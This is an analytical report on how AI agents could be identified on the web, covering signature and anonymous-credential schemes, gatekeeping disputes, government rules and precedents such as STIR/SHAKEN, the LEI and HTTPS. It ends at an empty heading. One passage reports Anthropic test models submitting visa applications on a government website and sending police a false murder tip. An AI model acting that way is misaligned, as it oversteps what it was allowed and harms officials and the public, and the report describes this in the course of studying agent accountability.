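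If the agent runs on its deployer's servers, the deployer could keep a copy of each proof the agent presents and use it to match a shop's complaint to a session. But the shop would have to know which deployer to ask, and PACT hides that. A deployer could use anonymous credentials while its agents browse and add an instance identifier when they pay.

Some people have good reason to run untraceable bots. Rescorla and Barnes give as examples a housing site that blocks a bot checking for discrimination and a government site that blocks one tracking law enforcement. If such a bot has an anonymous credential, the site can refuse it only by refusing everyone who relies on the same Anchor. This would partly answer the ACLU's concern about journalists and researchers, although a site might still recognise a bot by its internet address.

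### People who run their own agents

Someone who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home has no deployer to vouch for it. She can still use Web Bot Auth by signing her agent's requests under her own domain, but the signature provides little information to a site unfamiliar with that domain. Her signature also covers only her, while OpenAI's covers everyone who uses its agent, so other sites could use hers to track her, as they used X91.

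Small operators also have fewer tasks over which to spread the cost of identification. Suppose maintaining an identity that sites recognise costs $300 a year in fees and time. If better access is worth ten cents a task, as in the earlier model, a small operator would need 3,000 tasks a year to recover that cost, while a deployer with a million users would recover it in minutes.

Chan and colleagues warn that if sites begin to require identifiers, people who run their own agents could lose access or have to use a deployer. They would then have to send their requests through a company they may have chosen an open model to avoid. Chan and colleagues suggest automating how identifiers are issued, as Let's Encrypt did for website certificates. Identifiers would then be free and easy to get, but an attacker could collect thousands of them just as easily, so sites would have little reason to trust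 the identifiers.

PACT offers her more, because her agent could carry Credentials that she obtained as a person. A VPN company could vouch for her as a subscriber without approving the model she runs or even knowing about it. Someone without a subscription or established account would find it harder to get Credentials.

A dishonest user also controls what a self-run agent sends. He can leave out the identifier, create a new one for every request, or copy Chrome's User-Agent string. A requirement therefore burdens people who are willing to comply the most. In Chan and colleagues' example of telephone scams, the culprit could run the calling agents himself, so they suggest that the phone company require an ID before giving an agent a line. That can work for a service that checks every customer first, but it works much less well for an ordinary website, which also serves people who haven't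 identified themselves.

Dishonest users can borrow or buy credentials too. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. That concern hardly applies to an identifier that expires after one session. A researcher who has worked on internet-wide measurement predicts in *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that brokers will collect anonymous tokens and sell them. The brokers' price would then become C in the formula for deterring abuse, and competition between brokers would lower it.

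### Who decides which agents count as trusted

Issuers could make tokens harder to resell by tying them to particular devices, but this would give device makers control over who can use the web. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, already rely on the manufacturer's control of the device. Google's proposed Web Environment Integrity would have gone further by letting sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Google abandoned the plan in 2023 after critics objected that sites could use it to shut out new browsers.

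Cloudflare's list of signed agents drew a similar objection soon after it appeared. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Ingram quotes the developer Jordi Montes: "Get on their list or get treated like a trespasser." Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, also opposed making Cloudflare the gatekeeper. Ingram notes that Montes sells a payment service for agents and so stands to gain from their spread. But Ingram recalls that Cloudflare once stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, which Ingram calls a terrible site, even though Cloudflare's chief executive thought it dangerous for an infrastructure company to make such a decision.

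Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes a more practical criticism. It accepts that signatures are the right basis for identifying automated traffic, but objects to how Cloudflare decides whose signatures to list. Operators had to meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed agents whose traffic dropped off. These rules help Cloudflare's customers, because sites can rely more on a maintained list. But they also put new and specialised agents at a disadvantage, and an agent that serves one person might never send enough traffic to qualify.

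Cloudflare can point out that Web Bot Auth is an open draft and that sites choose whom to admit. Its fullest answer to the gatekeeping objection, published in April 2026, concerns anonymous credentials. In it, Cloudflare acknowledged that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." It wants many issuers, with each site free to choose among them, and proposes judging any new method by whether anyone can build their own device or browser, use any operating system, and still access the web. If approval from particular device makers became the only workable signal, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". By that test, a list that a self-run agent can't join is acceptable only while sites also serve agents that aren't on it.

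The PACT announcement described the token issuers as sites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'", but Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* points out that it didn't name them. TechSpot (2026) adds that the criteria could make some browsers less likely to receive tokens, even if nobody intends to exclude them. Mozilla's design is broader than the announcement suggests, since any website with a suitable relationship to its users could become an Anchor, and a Moderator could accept a new Anchor without a dominant company's permission.

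The ai.rud.is post argues that tokens could become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. Sites would first use them to let people skip CAPTCHAs. As more visitors carried tokens, sites would become more suspicious of visitors without them, until most sites turned those visitors away. The earlier model of refusal reached the same result. The excluded visitors could include the Internet Archive's crawlers, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers.

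Mozilla replies that someone without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another service, so nobody would be worse off than today. But Mozilla reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Sites may therefore stop accepting CAPTCHAs, leaving people without an Endorsement only accounts and logins, which PACT's supporters hope to make less common.

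The ai.rud.is post proposes requiring independent issuers to meet common standards, letting people appeal if they are refused a token, and exempting research and archiving tools. It also proposes that sites promise to speed up visitors with tokens but never penalise those without. That promise would be hard to keep on a busy site, because serving some visitors first makes the others wait longer.

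The post also questions the backers' motives, because Google earns more from people it can identify, Microsoft already sells identity services, and Cloudflare manages AI agents. It disputes a figure Cloudflare has used to support its case, that roughly 58% of traffic is automated. It cites an analysis by Davi Ottenheimer, who says that the figure counts only requests for web pages and that about two thirds of all traffic on Cloudflare's own dashboard is human.

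Even without such motives, convenience favours having few issuers. Rescorla and Barnes note that a bot's operator wants a few credentials that most sites will accept, and that the worst outcome would be frequent requests for a new one. They suggest following the system for website certificates, in which competing issuers must all meet the same requirements. A small firm could then choose among issuers, but it would still depend on whoever wrote the requirements.

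## Government requirements and procurement

Governments, unlike website owners and network providers, can punish a deployer that refuses to identify its agents, but they have rarely tried. The main laws in force require companies to disclose that a system is an AI, while most official work on identifying particular agents consists of guidance, pilots and proposals.

### What governments could learn from an identifier

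In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the department processed none of them. Separately, an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

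A signed deployer identifier on the first application would have let officials contact Anthropic in May, about five months before Anthropic contacted them. With an instance identifier, they could also have determined whether the 19 August applications came from one run or several, and so whether stopping a single run would be enough. Neither identifier would have helped unless someone had set up the test model to sign its traffic.

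Fraud investigators would gain most from instance identifiers when agents leave traces in many places. Suppose a tax agency finds 300 suspicious refund claims from 300 internet addresses. If all the claims carry one deployer's signature, the agency knows which company to ask about them. If they also carry the same user pseudonym, the agency probably has one suspect rather than 300. Chan and colleagues raise the option of including the user's verified identity in a field reserved for government. The agency could then identify the suspect without asking the deployer, but the deployer would lose its chance to object to an improper request.

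Identifiers could also help regulators enforce other rules. If a regulator ordered a deployer to withdraw a faulty version of its agent, a bank could check the version listed on each visiting agent's ID and report any agent still running the withdrawn version. A deployer identifier with a version number would be enough.

Public services have a further reason to want identifiers, because AI makes it easier to file forms and complaints. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were using that service themselves rather than delegating to autonomous agents. But if agents start filing objections, an official will want to know whether 500 agents represent 500 different residents. Many of those objections could be justified, and a government that finds them inconvenient could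 use identification to slow them down.

### Where a government can apply a rule

A government can require deployers to issue identifiers. This requirement works best for large companies with offices and assets in the country, but it doesn't cover agents that people run themselves. A government can instead require banks, telephone companies and other service providers to ask for an identifier before they serve an agent. Many of these firms already have to check their customers' identities. US banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, and must keep many of their records for five years.

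Chan and colleagues mention such retention periods when discussing how long an ID should remain available. In the earlier storage example, keeping text logs for five years instead of one would raise a deployer's bill from about $600 a month to $2,900. Privacy is therefore a stronger objection to long retention than expense.

Governments also buy AI services and run websites that agents visit, and they can often set conditions for both without a new law. For example, the State Department could ask agents to identify themselves on its visa form, although it would have as much trouble as any online shop detecting those that didn't.

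### Binding law

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT, and postponed other parts of the Act. But Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the package left the substance of those duties unchanged.

Under the first of those duties, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who learns they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. The duty also doesn't clearly cover agents that interact with software instead of people. An agent that telephones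 a hotel has to disclose that it is an AI, but one that fills in the hotel's booking form may not have to.

Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists 2 December 2026 as the end of the grace period for systems already on the market. The marks only have to show that an AI made the content, though Chan and colleagues note that watermarks and similar methods could also carry an ID.

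The EU rules that come closest to requiring session records apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The Omnibus postponed most of these duties to December 2027. A company could comply by keeping internal logs, without showing an identifier to anyone outside the company.

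Since September 2025, China has required the metadata of AI-generated files to include the service provider's name or code, which identifies the deployer, and a unique reference number. That number identifies the file, not the AI instance that generated it.

Some US states have narrower disclosure laws. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's 2024 law requires many businesses to disclose that they use generative AI when a customer asks. Neither law requires the business to identify the particular AI system. Britain has no general AI statute, so Loosemore's advice to turn away unsigned agents has no legal force there.

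The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that its statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that stayed silent. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't found, and Anthropic did not discover until late September what its model had done in May. Existing consumer law may add some pressure. Zweifel-Keegan argues in an opinion column, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, that a company's liability under that law extends to what its agents do.

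### Guidance from NIST, Singapore and China

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that writes technical guidance, most of which is voluntary for private companies. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes research on agent identity, according to IDMWORKS, a company that sells identity services. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing login and identity standards could work for agents.

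They asked the public whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)", which is close to the choice between identifying a deployed agent and identifying an instance. They also asked how to bind an agent's identity to a person's and how to make its logs tamper-proof. Their project would begin with agents inside organisations, where managers have more control. It would leave for later the outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the agents websites and investigators need the most help with.

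A government that wanted to require instance identifiers in 2026 would have had no finished standard to cite. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, that NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but the listing still described the project as planned. Engineers at the IETF were also at an early stage that month. Flanagan reports a "Birds of a Feather" session in which they discussed how to trace agents' actions. The IETF often holds such sessions before it decides whether to form a working group.

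Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and tie it to a supervising agent, a user or a department.

China's plans are broader. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued policy guidance on agents. Under the guidance, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and record their developers, capabilities and safety certificates. The guidance also calls for measures such as official filings, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

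Seven technical documents followed in June. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that they introduce a Chinese protocol for connecting agents and are partly a response to weak traceability and identity management. These documents are guidance too, but a notice from the Standardization Administration of China (2026) lists a planned mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. If the final standard includes identification, China could move from exploring agent identities to requiring them.

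### Buying power

Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) reports a speech on 10 August by Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies follow Zero Trust, an approach that gives users and devices only the access they need and keeps checking who they are. Cossa said AI agents upset this approach because they need broad access to work independently, and that the solution has to start with a common identity system. The government has no such system across its agencies. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

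The article describes the requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. Such a certificate would probably identify a deployed agent but not each of its sessions. At the same conference, Admiral Frank Bradley of US Special Operations Command said that his command wants to detect break-ins "in minutes and not months" and to automate its network defences. Automatic defences would do less damage if they could cut off a single session instead of the whole agent.

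The US government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, so its requirements can change what suppliers build. But a supplier can often confine the change to its government product. A deployer that would earn $20 million from a federal contract would accept it if adding session identifiers to the version it sells to agencies cost $5 million. If the contract also required identifiers on the billion tasks a year that the deployer runs for the public, it would spend another $50 million, at the earlier cost of five cents a task, and it would refuse. Procurement can therefore fund the engineering, but it probably can't get deployers to show identifiers to outside websites.

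A government can also credibly promise that its own agents will identify themselves. In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to adopt DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner tell mail servers to reject unauthenticated messages sent in its name. By the deadline a year later, about three quarters of the agencies' domains complied. Ozment and Schechter had proposed a similar remedy for email. If agencies promised to sign every request from their AI agents, a bank could safely reject an unsigned request from an agent claiming to work for the tax office.

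### A US bill that trades registration for access

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents a right to use large platforms if the companies behind them register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. Warner's office (2026) released a draft for comment on 29 June, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) announced on 21 July that the senator was introducing the bill. It is a proposal, not law. Under the draft text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the exchange would work as follows:

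1. An agent's provider registers with the FTC. The FTC may accept the provider's own declaration, and it or an approved certification body has to evaluate the registration within 180 days.
2. Platforms that had more than 50 million US customers in any month of the past year must let registered agents act for users on the same terms as the users themselves.
3. A platform may refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn consent.
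4. A platform that refuses an agent on privacy or security grounds must report its reasons to the FTC, explain them to the provider and allow time for a fix. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

This addresses the commitment problem that arose between Amazon and Perplexity. Under the bill, a large shop that wanted to protect its advertising would need a security reason that could survive an appeal to block a registered agent, while an unregistered agent would have no right to enter. The shop could still charge reasonable fees and limit heavy use, so many disputes would probably move from the courts to the FTC.

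The draft bill would register providers rather than individual instances. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to users on request. NIST would identify or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for keeping records that others can audit. A deployer might satisfy all this with internal session logs. The bill would also let users have their records deleted, which protects their privacy but could destroy evidence of fraud.

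Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that penalties could apply per user. The maximum civil penalty under FTC rules was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, so a breach that affected 1,000 people could in theory cost a company $53 million.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding | That a system or piece of content is AI |
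| California and Utah laws | Binding | That a business is using a bot or AI |
| China's content-labelling rules | Binding | Service provider and item of content |
| White House reporting demand | No stated penalties | The company, after it finds an incident |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | A deployed agent and who is responsible for it |
| China's agent registration platforms | Policy to explore | Agents and their developers |
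| NIST demonstration project | Planned guidance | Agents inside organisations |
| AI AGENT Act | Proposal | The agent's provider |

### Signed telephone calls in the United States

The United States has already tried to reduce fraud by requiring phone companies to digitally sign calls. Scammers often fake the number that appears on a victim's phone. The TRACED Act of December 2019 led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company signs each call and grades how much it knows about the call's origin. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade in its spam filter.

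Large phone companies had to comply in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller ones had until June 2023, but the FCC shortened this to June 2022 for those without their own network equipment, after finding that they originated a disproportionate share of illegal calls.

Unwanted calls continued. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion automated calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell from about five million in the 2021 fiscal year to two million in 2024, but better blocking and more prosecutions may explain much of the drop.

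Many calls still arrived unsigned, partly because older telephone equipment can't pass a signature on. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that only about 40% of calls were signed on arrival in 2024. Signed calls could also be fraudulent, because a scammer could rent a real number and legitimately receive an A, or a phone company could give the grade carelessly. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls with a fake recording of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A even though they displayed someone else's number. It later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case.

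### Company codes in European finance

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who had dealings with it, partly because different firms recorded the same company under different names and codes. Governments then backed the LEI as a single worldwide system.

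Adoption of the legal entity identifier (LEI) was gradual until the EU made it a condition of trading. From 3 January 2018, investment firms could not carry out reportable trades for an eligible organisation that lacked an LEI. Two weeks before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator announced a six-month transition during which a firm could still trade for a client without an LEI if it first obtained the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf.

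The number of LEIs worldwide grew from about half a million in mid-2017 to more than a million in early 2018. Holders have to renew each year to keep their entries up to date, but roughly a third of the codes have lapsed.

### Why one requirement changed behaviour more than the other

| | STIR/SHAKEN | LEI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it identifies | The phone company that signed, and its confidence in the number | The client organisation |
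| Who checks the facts | The caller's own phone company | A separate issuer, using company registers |
| If the identifier is missing | The call usually goes through | The investment firm must refuse the trade |

The main difference was what happened to people who didn't comply. An investment firm could see at once that a client had no LEI, and broke the law if it traded anyway. The client wanted the trade and could get a code for less than about €100 a year, so it had a strong incentive to apply. A phone company couldn't refuse unsigned calls in the same way, because it would block too many wanted ones. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 calls are wanted, and 40% of both wanted and unwanted calls are signed. Blocking every unsigned call would stop 60 unwanted calls and 540 wanted ones.

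The companies doing the checking also had different incentives. A small phone company earns money from the calls it signs, including scam calls, while an LEI issuer earns a fee but has no stake in its client's trades. The FCC has since moved closer to the European approach. It keeps a database of phone companies that have filed plans against illegal calls, and other companies must refuse traffic from unlisted ones. In August 2025, it removed more than 1,200 companies from the database.

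Comparing STIR/SHAKEN call signing with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a little unfair to STIR/SHAKEN, because people judge it by whether scams stopped and judge the LEI by whether clients got codes. An LEI doesn't stop its holder from manipulating a market. Call signing did make it easier to find the phone company responsible for a call, and finding the responsible party is much of what investigators want from agent identifiers.

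A rule for agents could resemble either the LEI or STIR/SHAKEN. Requiring banks to refuse payments from agents without an identifier would work like the LEI wherever a bank could recognise an agent. Requiring all agents to sign their web requests would work more like STIR/SHAKEN, since most visitors would still send unsigned requests, which a site couldn't safely refuse. Neither system identifies anything as short-lived as an instance. No registry could check a million new sessions a day the way LEI issuers check companies, so the deployer would have to issue the session codes, and an outside body could verify only the deployer.

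### Who would support or oppose a mandate

Companies that sell identity systems have a reason to welcome a requirement for instance identifiers. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), for example, SpruceID told NIST that it builds digital identity tools that could be adapted for agents. Retailers such as Amazon would probably welcome a rule that agents must identify themselves but oppose a rule that retailers must admit them. Deployers of shopping agents have the opposite interest, so a bill that contains both rules gives each side a reason to oppose part of it. Civil liberties groups are likely to object to any rule that exposes journalists' research tools or lets officials trace users easily.

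Fixed compliance costs also burden small deployers more than large ones. Suppose registration, audits and legal advice cost every deployer $250,000 a year. That is 0.05 cents a task for a deployer with 500 million tasks a year, but 25 cents a task for one with a million, which is half of what the smaller deployer earns from a served task.

A large deployer might support a mandate because it would burden smaller rivals, but the deployer would also have to pay to identify its own agents. At five cents a task, that would cost it $25 million a year. To break even, it would have to win about 56 million tasks a year from its rivals, increasing its own volume by 11%. If it already issues identifiers, the mandate would add much less cost and be more attractive.

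Exempting small deployers would help them but could repeat a problem the FCC had, when phone companies with more time to comply carried many of the illegal calls. Warner's draft has no such exemption and requires even people who run an agent only for themselves to register as providers, although a simple declaration to the FTC might be enough.

### Agents run from abroad

The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and some others whose systems produce output used there. But a regulator can enforce a fine only if the company has something the regulator can act against, such as an office or paying customers. It has little power over a fraudster abroad who downloads an open model and runs it on rented computers. Zhao, a lawyer, notes that open-source agent technology has spread rapidly in China and elsewhere since late 2025, so more people can now do this.

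The LEI avoided much of this problem because the EU placed the duty on its own investment firms. A fund in New York or Singapore needed a code to trade through one of them, whatever its own government required. Similarly, a government could order its banks to ask for an identifier before they open an account for an agent, wherever the agent runs. This would cover agents that need a local account, but not those that only read websites, post messages or pay in stablecoins.

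The FCC also placed duties on gateway providers, the companies that bring foreign calls into the US network. The web has few equivalents, because a foreign agent can connect directly to an American site or rent an American server and appear to be local. A network provider such as Cloudflare could check signatures for the sites it protects, but no law requires it to, and many sites don't use such a provider.

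Foreign websites may not recognize the identifiers that even cooperative agents carry. For example, a German airline that checks only Web Bot Auth signatures would be unable to identify a Chinese AI travel agent whose identity exists only under China's protocol. Geopolitechs warns that if China and the United States develop incompatible systems for agents, the AI world could fragment as the internet has. It adds that the Linux Foundation, which coordinates open-source projects, has started an industry association to work on common protocols, and that the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo have joined.

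Shared technical standards would let the airline read the identifier, but the airline would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer. Governments accepted foreign LEIs partly because issuers in many countries follow the same rules and publish their data. Governments may be less willing to accept identifiers from a rival government's registry, especially for agents that handle money or official records.

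## How adoption incentives can be designed

Deployers that leave their agents unidentified often have good commercial or legal reasons, and almost no law forces them to change. Wider adoption therefore depends on changing what they gain or lose by identifying their agents. HTTPS, which encrypts and authenticates web connections, spread in a similar way. It went from a minority of page loads to the great majority in about five years, mostly without laws requiring it.

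### How HTTPS became normal

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but 20 years later most pages still loaded without it. HTTPS requires a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to a site's domain. Site owners usually had to pay for one, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer backed by Mozilla, EFF and others, opened to the public in December 2015 and removed most of that burden. The owner installs a program that requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt sends back a code for the program to publish on the site, checks that the code is there, and issues the certificate for free. The program renews the certificate automatically. Let's Encrypt served about 46 million websites in June 2017 and 192 million in February 2020.

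In August 2014, Google began to reward HTTPS pages by ranking them slightly higher in its search results, but said that this affected fewer than 1% of searches. It later penalized unencrypted pages by labeling them "Not secure" in its Chrome browser.

| Year | What changed for site owners | Share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS at year end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Let's Encrypt opened in December | About 40% |
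| 2016 | Free certificates were available all year | Just under half |
| 2017 | Chrome warned about pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, then about any unencrypted page where a visitor typed | 67% |
| 2018 | Chrome warned about all unencrypted pages from July | 77% |

By February 2020 the share had reached 81%. In the earlier adoption condition, Let's Encrypt lowered c, the cost of issuing an identifier. The search ranking slightly raised a1, how well a site was treated with HTTPS, and Chrome's warnings lowered a0, how well it was treated without HTTPS.

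The share of page loads using HTTPS rose by less than ten percentage points in 2016, when certificates were free but browser warnings had not begun, and by nearly 20 in 2017. This suggests that the warnings mattered, but Let's Encrypt was also growing quickly in 2017, and hosting companies were switching on its certificates for their customers. Big sites, which could always afford certificates, also account for most page loads, so these figures are weak evidence of how small sites responded.

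Making adoption cheap before pressuring holdouts probably mattered too. Chrome could warn visitors about every unencrypted page in 2018 partly because owners of small sites could add encryption for free. Companies could likewise buy a Legal Entity Identifier cheaply before the EU barred them from trading without one.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A website's certificate confirms that visitors have reached the site they wanted, such as an airline whose address they typed. It did not help them shut the site out of a market. A shop can use an agent's identifier to recognize that the visitor belongs to a competitor, which is why Meta had reason to fear giving Muse a name that Amazon could block. E, the added cost of being traceable, was close to zero for most websites but may be most of the cost for a deployer. In the earlier example, making identifiers free would lower the improvement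 in access that a deployer needs only from ten percentage points to eight.

HTTPS also helped websites directly by stopping other networks from inserting advertisements into their pages or reading their customers' passwords. A deployer can get the internal benefits of instance identifiers without showing the identifiers to anyone.

Chrome also had so many users that a single company's warning reached nearly every site owner, and Google lost little by showing it. Shops decide separately how to treat agents, and a shop that refuses unidentified ones loses sales. A network provider that filters traffic for millions of sites could come closer to Chrome's position, but this would concentrate power. Search Engine Journal similarly expects PACT, the anonymous-credential proposal, to give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents rely on.

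### Why rival standards make waiting attractive

A deployer that expects to identify its agents eventually may still prefer to wait until one standard wins. Suppose supporting a standard costs $100,000, and one of two rivals will win within a year. The eventual winner is already worth $5,000 a month in better access, while any work on the loser is wasted. A deployer that chooses now is equally likely to gain $60,000 over the year or waste $100,000. On average it does $20,000 worse than if it had waited, but if every deployer waits, neither standard wins.

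This problem is smaller when standards share a foundation. If 70% of the work carries over from one standard to the other, a wrong choice wastes only $30,000, and choosing now becomes $15,000 better than waiting. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes already share Web Bot Auth as a foundation.

Other parts of a purchase are less settled. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, the merchant has to know which agent is asking, the payment provider needs proof that the user agreed, and everyone needs a record of who is responsible for mistakes. AAIF says no single protocol covers a full purchase across the whole web.

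One candidate for part of this work is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed to connect agents with merchants. In slides for the web standards body W3C, Handa (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe and Target among its supporters. A newer candidate, the Personal Agent Protocol, has some of the same backers.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced the protocol with Meta on 6 October 2026, according to *Bret Taylor*, a page of posts by Sierra's co-founder. The named partners were Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. A draft followed on 9 October with 35 more partners, and version 1.0 on 13 November.

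The protocol, nicknamed Poppy, is meant to replace a choice between two extremes. At present a company either blocks an agent or lets it log in as the user and do anything the user can. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user signs in, and requires the user's approval for a booking. A visit works as follows:

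1. The company publishes a file, poppy.json, which gives its name and explains how agents can start a session and sign in.
2. The agent reads the file and starts a session. It can begin as a guest, for example to check whether something is in stock.
3. If the task requires an account, the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. This uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password.
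4. The company recognises the same session across its website, its programming interfaces and any conversation with its own agent. For the last two, the visiting agent presents a short-lived signed token.

That token is closer to an instance identifier than a Web Bot Auth signature is, because it is tied to one user's session rather than shared by everyone who uses the deployer's product. But the company being visited issues the token, and it works only with that company. This protects the user, because two shops can't use their tokens to combine records, but it also prevents them from using the tokens to recognise the same misbehaving agent. If the deployer stored a reference to each token with its log, it could still trace a shop's complaint to the right session.

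A company may also let the agent sign in with the user's email address and password, which would continue one of the practices Amazon objected to when it blocked Muse.

Version 1.0 is out but still in early use. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Muse now checks every site it visits for a Poppy file and that Shopify automatically publishes one for every shop it hosts. Shopify's merchants have nothing to install, much like site owners whose hosting companies switched on HTTPS for them. But on 17 November, the files at three Shopify shops and at Mercury, which offers online banking, still followed version 0.4, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 can't use them. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still on the roadmap.

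By then the protocol had more than 100 partners, and the post describes the logos of OpenAI and Visa among them. Neither Amazon nor Google was among the partners named at launch. Dina (2026) noted in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's rival Trusted Agent Protocol. Large companies can sensibly hedge by joining several standards, so partner lists are weak evidence of which standard will win. A small deployer doesn't have the resources to build for all of them.

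The protocol also doesn't solve the commitment problem, because each company decides which agents to allow. Amazon could adopt it and still refuse Muse. Neely (2026), a consultant, warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a free protocol can be expensive to rely on if a few companies control how agents find businesses, what permissions they get by default, and who can see each session. Neely adds that the protocol can determine who gets in but not "who answers when the agent gets it wrong."

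### Work at Cloudflare and the IETF

Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, announced on 5 November, is another attempt at a common approach. Cloudflare says the coalition aims to identify, allow and manage agent traffic safely. The coalition plans to take its work to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members are unnamed. A deployer deciding whether to wait for a standard would want to know whether Meta, OpenAI and the largest shops belong. Cloudflare's post also treats agents on the user's own device separately, so the standard might not cover an agent like Comet.

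Several IETF groups are working on different parts of the problem. One is standardising Web Bot Auth, and Flanagan describes other discussions at the November meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group, which works on delegated access, held a joint session with WIMSE, a group concerned with identifying running software across several systems. Another session, AUDIT, covered delegation and tracing what agents do. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use these methods, and what information to send, will be at least as hard as building them. Even a technically successful standard could leave each deployer to decide whether to identify the instance.

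On 22 November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols that let agents communicate. Shared protocols would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong standard. But agents can exchange messages without showing a lasting identifier, so companies that work together on communication may not do the same on accountability.

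### Asking only where the stakes are high

A site can have good reason to demand identification for some actions and not others. The threshold described earlier, the share of abusive requests above which a site gains by refusing unidentified agents, depends on what an honest request earns and what an abusive one costs. Both vary by action. If a page view earns one cent and an abusive view costs one cent, the threshold is 50%. If an order earns $50 and a fraudulent one costs $5,000, the threshold is about 1%. A shop could therefore let anonymous agents read its pages and ask for an identifier at checkout.

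Deployers would find identifiers easier to accept if they paid to identify only the tasks that earn them the most. People who browse for sensitive information would keep their privacy, and researchers could still collect public prices.

The drawback is that a fraudster can test the shop's defences anonymously and identify the agent only for the final order, so the shop can't connect the order to the earlier tests. A deployer could partly fix this by logging the whole session from the start but showing the identifier only at checkout. An investigator could then see what the agent had done earlier, but the shop still couldn't have stopped it at the time.

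### Rewards that don't depend on exclusion

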